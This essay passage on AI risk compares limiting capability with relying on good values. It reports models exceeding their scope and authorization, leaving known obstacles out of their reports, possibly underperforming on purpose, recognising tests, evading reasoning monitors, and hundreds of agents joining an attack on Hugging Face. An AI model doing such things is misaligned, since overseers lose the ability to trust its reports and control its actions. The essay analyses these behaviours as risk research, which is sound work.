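Capability also sets an upper limit on the harm. A model that can't break into a power station won't do so, however bad its values are. But testers can underestimate capability, particularly if a model does badly on purpose. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi notes that OpenAI's newest models did slightly worse than earlier ones on some tests of dangerous biological knowledge, and worries that the newer models may have held back, though nothing he reports shows that they did. A low score is convincing evidence of low capability only if the model tried, so even a capability threshold partly depends on the model's propensities.

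### Two decisions about Astra

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. It released the model to the public but, because of what the model could do, limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of approved users.

Later that month OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model wasn't as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization". OpenAI was also dissatisfied with how the model reported its work to users. The company could offer GPT-6 Astra without its most dangerous functions because they formed a fairly distinct group. A tendency to exceed instructions is much harder to separate from the rest of a model, since it can affect almost any task.

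OpenAI has since released several more models at the Critical level. By late October, ordinary paying subscribers could use GPT-6.1 Terra, which has the protections that OpenAI built for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says Terra is more likely than its predecessor to stay within its instructions and to be honest about its limitations. On 17 November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. By then it had also resumed training its most capable systems after a brief pause, this time without internet access.

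Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes an internal test in which models tried to exploit recently disclosed flaws in browser software. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 53.5% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 31.5%. In a separate evaluation, no model broke into a fully protected target. OpenAI made its default restrictions stricter as a result, and admits that they prevent some legitimate research.

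PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* gives a more alarming account. It reports that two weeks before the release, only approved security teams could use OpenAI's most capable cybersecurity model, and that now anyone could buy models with comparable abilities. Both accounts can be true, because the models may have these abilities but refuse to use them for most customers. Protection then depends on how reliably the models refuse. In early tests, the new models were worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to get around their rules, so OpenAI adjusted which requests they refuse.

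The behaviour of the GPT-6.2 models makes it hard to say whether OpenAI fixed what was wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra. They performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. thezvi argues that steady scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.

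The decisions also differ in how easily outsiders can check them. The Critical threshold is defined by what a model can do, so another tester could in principle repeat the assessment. OpenAI explained holding back GPT-6.1 Astra by comparing the model with what the company wanted, but didn't specify what result would have been good enough.

### How experts rate the two dangers

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds from September to November 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. From a list of 24 AI risks, each expert rated only those they knew about. They estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. After each round, the experts saw one another's ratings and anonymous reasons and could change their answers.

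They did so for two futures, one in which companies and governments take no further measures specifically against AI risks and one in which they take practical and cost-effective ones. "Dangerous capabilities" means AI that could cause mass harm through skills such as deception, cyberattack or weapons development. "AI misalignment" appears to be the study's short name for AI pursuing its own goals.

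| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no further measures | Chance with practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts therefore considered dangerous capabilities somewhat more threatening than misalignment. The difference is small relative to the uncertainty, as the 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. They expected practical measures to cut each risk by a little under half, so they don't seem to have considered flawed values much harder to address.

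The ratings can't show whether capability or values matter more, because the categories overlap. The definition of dangerous capabilities includes harm caused by malicious people or misaligned AI. An expert who thought capability was dangerous only when combined with bad values could still have rated dangerous capabilities above misalignment. The study also didn't cover which measures would work.

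The percentages may be too high. Saeri and colleagues point out that their experts were not trained forecasters, that worried people may be more willing to answer the survey, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The experts also disagreed strongly about how likely catastrophe was, and they answered before the incidents of summer 2026.

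### The cost of limiting capability

The main objection to limiting capability is that people would lose the benefits of capable AI. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, even a short delay would lead to many preventable deaths. He still accepts some delay because he thinks a year or two spent on alignment would greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

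Limits could also weaken defences. A model that finds software flaws can help a hospital repair its computers or a criminal attack them, and OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6.2 hinder some of the people who do repairs. Capable models also help safety researchers, as when Anthropic used one model to audit another. If slower progress in capability also slowed safety research, the failure rate in the earlier example might fall by only a quarter each year instead of half. Total harm would then rise by 50% a year, even if companies had slowed the growth in harm per failure to a doubling each year.

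This objection is stronger against a general halt than against narrow restrictions. A company can give approved security teams early access to a model and withhold its cyber functions from everyone else. Defenders often need that head start, because a hospital has to repair all its machines to stop an attacker who needs to find only one flaw.

### When one failure is too many

Relying on values has a different weakness, which is that a single failure by a capable enough system might be impossible to undo. Its developer couldn't then correct the training and try again, as Anthropic did after early versions of Mythos Preview misbehaved.

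Suppose a system has 10 million opportunities a year to cause an irreversible catastrophe and takes, on average, one in every 100 million. Its behaviour is almost perfect by ordinary standards, yet the chance of catastrophe is nearly 10% in the first year and about 63% over ten years. Testers would need about 300 million realistic tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate was that low.

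These numbers are based on the assumption that each failure is independent, but copies of one model share the same flaws. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so when one agent behaved badly, the others did not necessarily resist. A developer could use a different model as a monitor, or require a person's approval for any action that can't be undone. Either measure would reduce the opportunities for harm or the chance that an attempt succeeds, which good values alone don't do.
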